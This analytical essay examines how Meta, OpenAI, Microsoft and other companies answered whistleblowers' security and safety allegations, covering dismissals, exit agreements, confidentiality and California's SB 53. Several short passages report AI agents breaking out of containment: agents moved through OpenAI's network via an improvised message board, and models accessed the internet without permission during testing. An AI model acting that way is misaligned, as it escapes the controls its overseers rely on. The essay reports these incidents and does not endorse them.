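Meta could also cite a decision by the US Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which dismissed Baig's complaint. Employees who bring a Sarbanes-Oxley claim must first complain to the department, and OSHA investigates. The dismissal deserves some weight because the agency had no stake in the outcome. But OSHA's job was to decide whether Meta had unlawfully retaliated, and it could do that without finding out how many engineers could open users' data. The law also lets employees start again in federal court if the department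 has not reached a final decision within 180 days.

Meta won in court in March 2026 on the content of Baig's reports, not on its reasons for dismissing him. Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026) describes his claim as being about possible violations of the FTC order. Reporting a breach of a privacy settlement isn't enough to protect an employee under Sarbanes-Oxley. Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* explains that his reports did not relate to internal accounting controls, the checks that keep a listed company's books accurate.

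Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good* reports that in October 2026 Meta asked the court to permanently dismiss the fourth version of Baig's complaint. Meta now argues, among other things, that Baig has not shown that the managers he accuses of retaliation knew about the reports he says are legally protected. This answers the retaliation charge much better than a remark about performance does, because managers cannot punish an employee for reports they don't know about.

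Baig has to show who else knew what he told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. He wrote to Zuckerberg in January 2024. Bloomberg Law reports that Meta dismissed Baig soon after he told Zuckerberg that he had gone to the securities regulator. Zuckerberg's knowledge would matter if he took part in the decision to dismiss him or told the people who did. Otherwise, the managers may have acted on what they thought of Baig's work.

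Baig's performance reviews would be of limited help. The usual test is to compare an employee's ratings before and after the first complaint, but Baig says he found the failures shortly after arriving, so there may be hardly any earlier ratings to compare. The views of managers who had no part in the argument about security would be more useful, if there were any.

### The October 2026 dismissals

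On 1 October 2026 the public learnt that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Fox Business' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential company information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni published an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies.

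Their concerns had more to do with monitoring models and letting in outside auditors than with theft. Korbak and Balesni had worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well people can follow an AI model's reasoning by reading what it writes before it answers. Korbak had studied why this had become harder with OpenAI's Astra models. He was also the technical contact for METR in its review of the Hugging Face break-in. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

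In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted within the "working norms of the time". They worried that colleagues no longer knew what was allowed and would become afraid to disagree openly or work with outside experts. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving auditors less access.

OpenAI answered on X the next day. Its wording had changed since 1 October:

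| Subject | 1 October | 9 October |
|---|---|---|
| The people | "These individuals" | Jasmine, Mikita and Tomek |
| The investigation | "Our investigation confirmed" | A "thorough investigation" |
| The rules | Policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" | "Clear policies on handling sensitive information" |
| The harm | "Breaking the trust essential to our work" | A "significant breach of trust" |
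| The motive | No denial in the passages that reporters quoted | "Not about safety concerns or speaking out" |

The earlier wording comes from CBS News and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The later wording appears in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) and ABC News.

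OpenAI seems to have written the second statement with the letter in mind. The researchers had complained of abrupt dismissals and unclear rules, and the company responded by calling its investigation thorough and its policies clear. It gave readers no way to check either description. The only substantial addition is the denial of motive, which also responds to something the researchers had said.

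OpenAI made the same basic accusation on both dates, that the three had mishandled information. This consistency is a point in its favour, because employers who invent a reason sometimes change it when challenged. The accusation also escalated less than some coverage might suggest. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 9 October that the company had found a "pattern of misconduct", but CBS News had already reported that accusation on the first day.

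The first statement mentioned policies on both accessing and handling information, while the passages quoted from the second mentioned only handling. Wang says her own case was about access. According to Forlini, Wang said OpenAI told her it had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they never finished removing it. The omission may mean nothing, since "handling" can be shorthand for both, but it shows that one sentence about three people can cover a wide range of conduct.

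Korbak gave a different reason. He said OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him and was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. He added that the company gave this reason only orally, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests, but he did not say that OpenAI had told him so.

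OpenAI's denial is compatible with Korbak's account. If he sent METR something that OpenAI thought he should have kept inside the company, OpenAI would describe those messages as an information-handling problem, while he would describe them as safety work. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident in its comments to Fortune, but Forlini does not report that the company denied a link.

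The researchers wrote that they were not the source of a leak to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about the difficulty of monitoring Astra. In the statements reporters quoted, OpenAI had not accused them of that leak, so their denial does not answer its public accusation. According to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before he shared them. This defence concedes that he shared materials, and OpenAI may have disagreed with him about what was still sensitive. Aschenbrenner had made a similar defence two years earlier.

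Outside auditing was already a sensitive subject for OpenAI by early October. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had written to the company on 9 September with concerns about the limits OpenAI had set on METR's review. The timing is therefore consistent with OpenAI wanting to be rid of people who favoured more openness, but equally with it having good reason to watch what its staff were sending to METR, particularly after the leak to The Information.

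Much is still missing from OpenAI's account:

- what information each person mishandled, and which policy they broke
- which organisation received it, if any did
- whether all three did the same thing
- whether the disclosure harmed OpenAI or anybody else

The company has legitimate reasons to leave some of this out. A precise description could reveal the information it wanted to protect, and publishing accusations about named people risks a defamation suit. But neither reason accounts for withholding a written explanation from the researchers themselves, as Korbak says the company did in his case.

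The accusation also suggests weaknesses in OpenAI's own security. If three employees mishandled sensitive information in a "pattern", the company's controls failed to stop them the first time, but the company eventually noticed. Wang could apparently still open an executive's email after she no longer needed to, whether or not she misused that access. This is a small example of the excessive permissions that other staff had complained about, although it rests on Wang's description of what OpenAI told her.

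### How to test the stated reason

OpenAI could support its charge with the policy in force at the time, a record of what each researcher opened or sent, and a list of who was allowed to receive it. For messages to METR, the most important document would be the agreement on what METR could see. The charge looks weak if Korbak stayed within that agreement, but if he knowingly sent something it excluded, OpenAI can show a real breach, even if METR needed the material to do its work properly.

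Both Aschenbrenner and the three researchers answered that everyone did the same. This is relevant but not a complete defence, because a rule still applies when most people ignore it, and a company can decide to start enforcing it, perhaps after a serious leak. Fair enforcement would normally begin with a warning to everyone, after which the next person to break the rule would lose their job whether or not they had criticised the company.

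Evidence of retaliation might show that managers began searching an employee's messages after a complaint, with no leak to prompt them, or that colleagues who shared similar documents kept their jobs. An email in which a manager connected the dismissal with the complaint would be stronger than either. Aschenbrenner says that managers told him in person that the two were connected, but he has offered no recording or document.

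A real breach does not rule out retaliation. People who study AI safety often talk to outside researchers, and over a couple of years many of them will have sent something that a strict reader could call sensitive. Suppose forty employees have done this, and the company reads the old messages of only the four who have annoyed its leaders. It finds four real breaches and dismisses those four for reasons that are true, while the thirty-six who kept quiet still have their jobs. Aschenbrenner described something like this when he said that a team had gone through all his communications before settling on a six-month-old document.

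Sarbanes-Oxley sets a two-step test for dismissals that may have had more than one reason. The employee must first show that the protected report contributed to the dismissal, but not that it was the only reason. The employer can still win by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. OpenAI had no listed shares in 2024 or 2026, so its former researchers could not readily use that law. But readers can apply the second step to their cases by asking whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone who shared the same material and had never criticised the company.

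The company could publish, without naming anyone, how many employees it had found sharing sensitive information outside its procedures over the past two years, and how many of them it had dismissed. If it dismissed nearly all of them, including people who had never raised a safety concern, its account of October 2026 would be much easier to believe.

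## General assurances and appeals to confidentiality

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI after three years, so the company could not answer his criticism by giving reasons for firing him. On 17 September 2024 he told a US Senate subcommittee that there had been "long periods of time" when vulnerabilities would have allowed him or hundreds of colleagues to bypass access controls and steal the company's best models, including GPT-4 (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*).

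By his account, the controls existed but had gaps. He did not say that hundreds of people had permission to copy the weights, or that anyone had taken them. Because he named GPT-4, at least one of these periods must have come after OpenAI trained that model, probably in late 2022 or later. An intruder who hijacks an engineer's account can also try to exploit such gaps.

Saunders's testimony is stronger evidence of what he could have done than of what hundreds of others could have done, although engineers with similar accounts would normally face the same controls. He did not describe the vulnerabilities, date them or say whether logs would have exposed a thief. He may have left out some of these details deliberately, because explaining how to steal a model could help somebody do it. OpenAI's records of when it found and repaired each flaw would show how long the periods of vulnerability lasted.

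No public reply from OpenAI to this claim has come to light, though the company may have made one. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists witnesses including Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, and Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, but nobody who spoke for OpenAI. The silence means a little more than a missing denial in a news story, because OpenAI has had two years to respond, but its press office may never have been asked directly about the testimony.

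OpenAI said in November 2026 that the monorepo does not hold the weights. This does not answer Saunders, because he did not say where the weights were, and flaws in access controls can expose files wherever a company keeps them.

He told the senators that OpenAI "publicly claims to take security seriously" and "will say that they are improving". Elana Widmann made both claims in a statement two years later. This reply was easy to predict, because almost any company would say the same.

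### Two assurances, two years apart

Saunders had also signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of 4 June 2024 from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories wrote that AI companies know a great deal about "the adequacy of their protective measures" but have only weak obligations to share what they know, and that confidentiality agreements stop staff from speaking. They did not allege that any company guarded its weights badly.

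The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body. They also wanted a culture of open criticism, and protection for people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, told The New York Times that the company was "proud of our track record" on capable and safe systems. She agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and said OpenAI would continue to engage with governments, civil society and other communities, according to the statement reproduced by thezvi. She neither accepted nor refused any of the letter's four requests. She also did not name employees among the groups OpenAI would engage with, though the letter was about what employees may say.

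Widmann's statement of November 2026 follows much the same pattern, describing the company favourably and then promising to carry on. With a few nouns changed, either statement could have answered the other complaint. Widmann's reply was better overall because OpenAI also sent Reuters some facts about its repositories.

OpenAI's executives had been more informative in private. They told the two employees in Business Standard's story that testing had to keep up with the release schedule. The reply was unflattering, but it gave a reason that anyone with the schedule could check.

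A public assurance is evidence of good security only if a well-protected company is more likely to give it than a badly protected one. In terms of odds:

odds of good security after the statement = odds before × (chance that a well-protected company says it ÷ chance that a badly protected company says it)

Suppose that 95% of well-protected companies and 95% of badly protected ones would say that they take security seriously. Both kinds are equally likely to say it, so the statement should not change anyone's mind about how well a company is protected. Now suppose a company says that at most 20 people can copy its model weights and that a named outside firm confirmed this in March. If 30% of well-protected companies would say this, against 3% of badly protected ones, then well-protected companies are ten times as likely to say it. A reader who started at even odds should now put the odds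 at ten to one that the company is well protected.

With the same invented numbers, well-protected companies omit the specific statement 70% of the time and badly protected ones 97%. If a company omits it, a reader who was 50% confident that the company was well protected should become slightly less confident, at about 42%. General assurances leave the reader's confidence roughly unchanged.

The fraction for a general assurance may not be exactly 1, since a company in the middle of an embarrassing breach might avoid boasting about its security, for instance. But the difference is probably too small to matter much.

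### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew enormous attention, and some coverage called him a whistleblower. He complained that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were racing towards AI that improves itself. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that neither company was acting responsibly. In the passages reporters quoted, he made no claim about who could copy Anthropic's weights or read its research.

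Coxon came closest to the subject in an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that companies under pressure would "skip steps in the oversight process". He also mentioned the recent incidents in which AI models hacked into outside systems. Those were failures to contain a model, and they are weak evidence about whether a thief could take one.

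Coxon thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about China, which helped people justify pressing on. Leopold Aschenbrenner had made nearly the opposite complaint about OpenAI, where he thought leaders worried too little about Chinese spies. Both could be right, since Coxon was talking about the danger of a rival building faster and Aschenbrenner about the danger of a rival stealing.

Coxon had less reason than most witnesses to protect Anthropic's share price, since he left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI, though he criticised that company too. But he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, as a researcher on model training, so his silence about access controls is weak evidence that they were good.

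*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Two of its employees did respond, and they agreed with the researcher who resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, said he was writing in a personal capacity. These admissions are unusually frank, but they come from individual employees and concern alignment, not security.

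Ramana Kumar, a former Google DeepMind employee, and Neel Nanda, a current one, were among the signatories of the Right to Warn letter. A Google spokesman declined to comment, which thezvi preferred to OpenAI's answer, but there was no allegation about Google's security to deny. Nanda said he had nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employers and had signed because he believed staff at every laboratory needed the right to warn.

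Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued over his dismissal in September 2025. He claims that xAI fired him for complaining repeatedly that it neglected safety while developing its Grok chatbot, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). The article does not mention theft or access to weights.

The record at these three companies contains no clear case of an employee alleging weak protection of model weights or secrets and the company replying. This doesn't mean their security is better than OpenAI's, because some of them have had lapses that became known in other ways.

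According to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), a packaging error in March 2026 caused Anthropic to publish about 500,000 lines of source code for its coding tool, Claude Code. The leak exposed proprietary technology and internal plans. Anyone could download the code, so the leak was public without an allegation from staff.

An xAI employee exposed a key that gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, including some that appeared to be unreleased. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that GitGuardian, a firm that looks for leaked credentials, alerted the employee on 2 March 2025. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian told xAI's security team, which asked it to submit the problem through the company's bug bounty programme. Such a key lets someone send questions to a model without copying its weights. But a worried employee might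 still tell a reporter about a key that stayed valid for nearly two months after a warning.

An allegation becomes public only if someone notices a weakness, decides to speak and finds a reporter who will print the story. Suppose one company has 20 serious weaknesses, each with a 5% chance of becoming public, and another has four, each with a 50% chance. The first company can expect one public allegation and the second two, although the first is much less secure.

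These chances could easily differ between real companies, so the number of stories is a poor way to rank them. Staff may stay silent because they own shares, fear for their jobs or trust the internal channels. Reporters also write more about OpenAI than about most of its rivals. Nolan notes that most public criticism from departing researchers has been aimed at OpenAI, though Huamani points out that Anthropic has also had prominent resignations tied to safety.

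### What confidentiality can protect

Some companies answer questions by saying that they cannot discuss the subject. In June 2026, during a dispute over a US government order against an Anthropic model, an Amazon spokesperson said that the company does not share details of its discussions with governments about cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). No employee had accused Amazon of anything in that case, but companies commonly reply this way, declaring a subject off limits without explaining what harm an answer would do.

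A company may refuse to answer for any of four reasons, each covering different information. The most obvious is that an answer could help an attacker, as a description of an unfixed flaw would.

Employee privacy is a fair reason not to publish somebody's disciplinary record, and it partly explains why OpenAI gave so few details about the researchers it dismissed in October 2026. But it is a poor reason to withhold totals, such as the number of people who can open a file, because publishing them does not compromise anyone's privacy.

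Legal privilege protects what a client and a lawyer tell each other to get or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). If an engineer tells the company's lawyer that 300 people can copy the weights, the message is privileged, but the company can't refuse to give the number merely because a lawyer has heard it. Hiring an investigator through a law firm doesn't always make the report privileged either. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach, even though its lawyers had arranged the work. Companies reasonably worry about quoting from a privileged report, because a court may then make them disclose more of it.

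Trade secrets are valuable because competitors don't know them. Training methods qualify easily, but the date of a security test usually doesn't, because knowing it wouldn't help a rival build anything. US law also requires the owner to have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. A company that admits that hundreds of engineers could have taken its secrets may find it harder to sue someone who did. This gives its lawyers a reason to avoid the admission even when the facts would be useless to an attacker.

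Companies seldom say which of these reasons they are relying on. A reporter can ask which one applies, and whether publishing a rough figure or last year's figure would cause the same harm.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught in France, set out six requirements for military ciphers in 1883. The best known is that the system must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. Only the key has to stay secret. Many people have to know how a cipher works, and they need years to replace it but can change a key the same day.

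The idea applies reasonably well to AI companies. Hundreds of current and former employees know how a large company arranges its access controls, and a foreign government can hire or bribe one of them. Defences that fail once these arrangements are known would probably not stop a government.

But Kerckhoffs's principle fits a company less well than a cipher, because a company's systems always contain flaws that nobody has found, and a map of the network saves an intruder time. Kerckhoffs also said only that a system should survive disclosure, not that anyone must disclose it. His principle is most useful for testing excuses. If a company says that publishing a fact would endanger its weights, one can ask whether the defence depends on attackers not knowing that fact.

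| Security fact | Safe to publish? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What an audit covered, who did it and how many serious problems remain | Usually | The total does not describe the problems |
| How many people can copy the weights | Yes, at least as a rounded figure | An attacker still needs to know who they are and how to use their accounts |
| When outsiders last tested the defences | Yes | The date does not help anyone get in |
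| Who can copy the weights | No | Spies would know whom to approach |
| Details of an unrepaired flaw | No | An attacker can use it immediately |
| How large a transfer sets off an alarm | No | A thief could stay just below the limit |

Of the facts a company might publish, it is least clear that details of an audit should be public. A company that reveals that an audit left out its backup storage tells attackers which system went unchecked. It could reasonably withhold that detail until a later audit has covered the storage. Laws that require AI companies to publish safety documents also allow redactions, partly because some details could help attackers.

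Publishing the number of people with access is easier to defend. A company where 900 people have access could object that the figure would encourage spies to try bribery. It might, but the company could deal with that by giving fewer people access.

Anthropic has published information more sensitive than any of these totals. A version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, included a security standard that covered organised criminals, corporate spies and basic risks from staff, but excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state. Attackers could learn from this roughly which threats the standard was not meant to stop.

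OpenAI too has released detailed and embarrassing facts about its security. Its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in gives dates for missed warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to AI agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff let the test continue. An internal team had seen an agent using the board a month earlier. OpenAI expressly admitted that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. The failure involved the company's own agents, but the report shows that OpenAI can publish when it received a security alert and how its staff responded.

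The company declined to share the logs that Casar had requested but told him and Doris Matsui, another member of Congress, that it was building automated shutdown systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). There can be good reasons to withhold logs, since raw logs may contain internal addresses, employees' names and signs of what the monitoring misses.

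Those reasons do not cover another of the congressman's questions. In his follow-up letter, Casar says OpenAI had still not told him how many times models in its training and testing environments had accessed the internet without permission. He notes that a footnote in OpenAI's answer acknowledged earlier activity. A count would not reveal names or addresses. OpenAI may not have had a reliable count, but it could have told him that.

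### How confidentiality binds the accuser

Employees also have a duty of confidentiality, and in 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had extended it to criticism of the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that April, wrote that OpenAI asked him to sign a promise never to criticise it. He understood from the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI that he would lose shares he had already earned if he did not sign within 60 days. He and his wife decided to give up the money. According to thezvi, OpenAI offered Aschenbrenner equity worth close to a million dollars if he signed his exit documents, and he also refused.

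Vox, the news site that first reported the terms in May 2024, wrote that even acknowledging the agreement could violate it. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing about OpenAI's security was satisfied or had signed the agreement. If a company refuses to discuss its defences and terms like these prevent former staff from doing so, readers have only general assurances and anonymous complaints to go on.

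Some duty of confidentiality is reasonable. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that the Right to Warn letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement, and that this could be "outright dangerous". His case is strong for training methods or unrepaired flaws. The signatories had already addressed part of his objection by accepting that staff should protect trade secrets and use internal channels first where adequate ones existed.

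His argument is much weaker when applied to facts that a company could safely publish itself. Saunders gave the Senate a rough number of engineers and the name of a model but withheld the method, so an attacker could have done very little with what he disclosed.

### Altman's denial and the documents

OpenAI's chief executive made specific statements about the company's exit agreements, and journalists then published documents that readers could compare with them. This has rarely happened with allegations about weights or secrets, so the dispute is useful here even though it was not about security.

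Sam Altman responded on X in May 2024, soon after Vox's first story. He expressly admitted that OpenAI's exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said it should never have been there, and apologized. He also said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and wrote of the practice, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

His denial about taking back equity is narrower than the complaint. Kokotajlo and others had objected to the *threat* of losing it, which could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out.

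Vox then published company documents. One letter, signed by OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity, which matches what Kokotajlo described. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers for the company that held staff equity, and those papers gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel equity or block its sale.

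The documents confirm Altman's admission and do not contradict his claim that nobody had lost vested equity. They make his denial of knowledge harder to believe but don't disprove it. Chief executives sign long documents drafted by lawyers, and he may not have read the clauses. He may also have meant that he didn't know how staff were using them. Kokotajlo wrote that it was concerning that leaders who had signed off on the policies now said they had not known about them.

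Altman also said that his team had been correcting the paperwork for about a month, so somebody at OpenAI knew of the problem before the press reported it. That detail was probably meant to show good faith, and it does, but it also means that the company had been working on the fix without telling former employees.

OpenAI later said that it would not enforce the old promises, but thezvi objected that declining to enforce a promise is very different from cancelling it. A former employee who wanted to describe a security flaw would have had good reason to ask OpenAI to cancel the promise.

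In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's employee agreements. Senator Charles Grassley, who wrote to OpenAI about the agreements, cites the whistleblowers' letter of 1 July to the SEC's chair and a Washington Post report of 13 July. According to the Post, they alleged that OpenAI made staff seek its permission before giving information to federal authorities and waive their right to whistleblower rewards. SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct people who want to report possible breaches of securities law. DailyAI's *Senate probes OpenAI's safety and governance after whistleblower claims* (2024) reports that five senators led by Brian Schatz also asked OpenAI to answer questions about its safety practices and employee agreements by 13 August.

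OpenAI told the Post that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures, that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms, and that it believed in "rigorous debate". The change to the exit terms was a real concession, though it covered criticism of the company, not reports to the government. A current policy also cannot show what earlier agreements required, so one would have to read the agreements that staff had signed.

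## What changes when a false statement carries a legal penalty

Sam Altman used X to answer complaints about OpenAI's exit papers. An inaccurate post there usually brings a company little more than embarrassment. No general US law forbids lying to reporters or the public. But an executive who lies to a congressional committee or a federal regulator may be committing a crime, and a company that misleads investors or customers can face a lawsuit. Companies therefore have good reason to answer the same question differently for different audiences.

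### Reporters, legislators and regulators

Under section 1001 of the federal criminal code, anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency, or in a congressional committee's investigation, risks up to five years in prison. Perjury, which requires an oath, carries the same maximum. Prosecutors rarely bring either charge over testimony to Congress, but lawyers prepare witnesses with both in mind.

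Perjury law deals with false answers much better than with incomplete ones. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but it implied that he had never had a personal account there, when in fact he had. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the lawyer should have asked a follow-up question.

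Reporters on deadline have little time for follow-up questions, and members of Congress often have five minutes each for questions. A regulator can serve a subpoena, ask again a month later and compare the answers with the company's own emails. OpenAI could decline to give Greg Casar its logs partly because he had asked only by letter. Regulators are therefore the most likely to get a full answer, though they often keep it confidential.

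### What Microsoft told ProPublica

On one day in June 2024, Microsoft answered both the press and Congress about security. That morning the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published the story of Andrew Harris, who worked at Microsoft from 2014 to 2020. While investigating a 2016 break-in, Harris had found a weakness in Active Directory Federation Services, a Microsoft product that lets people sign in once to use many programs. Intruders who had got into an organisation's own server could copy a key from it, forge sign-in tokens and enter the organisation's cloud accounts as any user, leaving hardly any trace.

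Harris wanted Microsoft to tell customers to turn off the single sign-on feature until it had a better fix. By his account, Microsoft's security response centre declined to act because an attacker would first have to break into the customer's server. He says a product manager told him the change could upset the federal government and hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a large Pentagon contract. In 2017 the security firm CyberArk published the attack technique and called it Golden SAML, after the sign-in standard involved.

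Harris left in August 2020, four months before the SolarWinds attack became public. Russian state hackers had hidden malicious code in software from SolarWinds, a Texas company, and used Golden SAML to take data from some of their victims.

Harris now works for a competitor of Microsoft, which gives him a motive to criticise it. But his former boss confirmed sending him to the response centre, three colleagues remembered his complaints, and an official at the New York Police Department confirmed that Harris warned him about the weakness. The claim about the contract has less support because it depends on Harris's memory of a conversation.

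Microsoft did not dispute Harris's account. Its spokesperson gave ProPublica a general assurance that protecting customers was "always our highest priority", and said that Microsoft's assessment of the issue had "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus". This means that Microsoft knew about the issue and looked at it more than once, but it doesn't establish when. The company also said that it considers "potential customer disruption" when deciding what to fix, which is fairly close to one of the reasons Harris remembered hearing.

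The claim about a consensus has some support. Lavi Lazarovitz of CyberArk said that when his firm described the technique to other researchers, many of them asked what the big deal was. But after the SolarWinds attack, Microsoft advised customers to turn off the feature, as Harris had proposed three years earlier.

### What Brad Smith accepted

ProPublica's story appeared at 5 am, and the House Committee on Homeland Security began its hearing at 1.15 pm the same day (Miller, 2024, *TRANSCRIPT*). Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testified under oath that "we accept responsibility for each and every finding in the CSRB report". The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), a government body, had investigated a different attack, in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key in 2023 to read the email of senior US officials.

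Every version of this admission concerns the 2023 attack. In his written testimony, *Microsoft's Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection*, Smith accepted responsibility for "each and every one of the issues cited" by the board, as quoted in GeekWire. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI* (2024) describes him as accepting responsibility for the intrusion itself, which affected 22 organisations and more than 500 people. He had submitted the written testimony two days before ProPublica's story appeared.

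Smith's acceptance of the board's findings therefore did not cover Harris's claim. The findings and the claim are easy to confuse because both attacks involved forged sign-in tokens. But the board had criticised a culture that "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management", according to ProPublica. By accepting that criticism, Smith conceded a general failing that makes Harris's claim more believable.

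Several members of the committee asked Smith about the article, and two used it to challenge things he had said. In written testimony to the Senate in 2021, he had said that Microsoft's specialists learnt of Golden SAML at the same time as everyone else, when the 2017 paper came out. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, asked whether he now agreed that this was incorrect. Smith did not answer the question, saying he had been at the White House that morning and had not read the article.

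Delia Ramirez, a Democrat from Illinois, asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, what he had meant when he said earlier that the company responds to vulnerabilities immediately. "It's right away," he said, before complaining about articles timed to dominate hearings. He pointed out that the Russians had got in through SolarWinds's product and called Golden SAML a vulnerability "in the entire industry standard". He also offered to have a better-informed discussion a week later.

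In 2021 Smith had told Congress that the SolarWinds hackers had not exploited a vulnerability in any of Microsoft's products or services. The two statements are compatible if the weakness was in the standard rather than in Microsoft's product, though a customer whose Microsoft software followed the standard might not care about the difference. Even if the 2021 statement was false, it would be a crime only if Smith knew it was false, and ProPublica does not report that he knew of Harris's warnings at the time.

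Smith also qualified his acceptance of the board's findings. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, said the board had found that Microsoft had drifted from its founder's rule of putting security before new features. When another member asked Smith whether the company had drifted, he said no and suggested that other employees had come to rely too heavily on the security specialists.

Smith was frank about the 2023 attack but avoided the question about Harris, and he was under the same oath both times, so the oath alone does not explain his frankness. A government board had already documented the failures behind the attack, so he had little to gain by denying them, whereas nobody had made official findings about Harris's warnings.

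The hearing still produced information that a press statement would probably have left out. Smith announced that cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual performance part of senior executives' bonuses. When Magaziner asked how large that part was, Smith guessed 15% or 20% of their cash pay, which means security would affect about 5% to 7% of that pay.

### What California's SB 53 forbids

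California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, also applies to what AI companies tell reporters. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bars developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it.

A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a frontier AI framework describing how it deals with catastrophic risk, and must not mislead anyone about whether it follows the framework. The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement could still break the law.

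A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

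Only the state's attorney general can sue, and only large developers face the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That sum is tiny compared with what Anthropic raised in its listing. A lawsuit might worry a company more than the penalty, because the state could demand its internal emails.

The law lets companies redact the required documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A press office that declines to discuss security doesn't have to explain what it is withholding or keep a record of it.

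### Whether it covers a spokesperson's line

A statement can break this law only if it is about catastrophic risk or the company's framework and is specific enough to be false or misleading. "We take security seriously" is too vague to break it.

Statements about model weights are most likely to pass both, because the framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. If OpenAI's weights were in the monorepo, its statement to Reuters that they were not could be a violation. OpenAI's claim that it regularly reviews its internal testing tools might also qualify if it were false, because the framework must cover dangers from a company's own use of its models. There is no evidence that either statement is false.

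Statements about algorithmic secrets probably fall outside the law, because its definition of catastrophic risk refers to what a developer does with its own model, and someone who steals a training method uses it to build a different one. The law therefore probably doesn't cover much of what OpenAI's staff complained about in November 2026, such as research notes on Slack.

The ban on misleading statements could cover answers that would not count as perjury. Suppose an employee takes a company's weights and the company says, "No outsider has copied our weights." Like Bronston's answer, this is literally true but leaves a false impression. California could argue that it was misleading, though a court would have to decide whether it was *materially* misleading.

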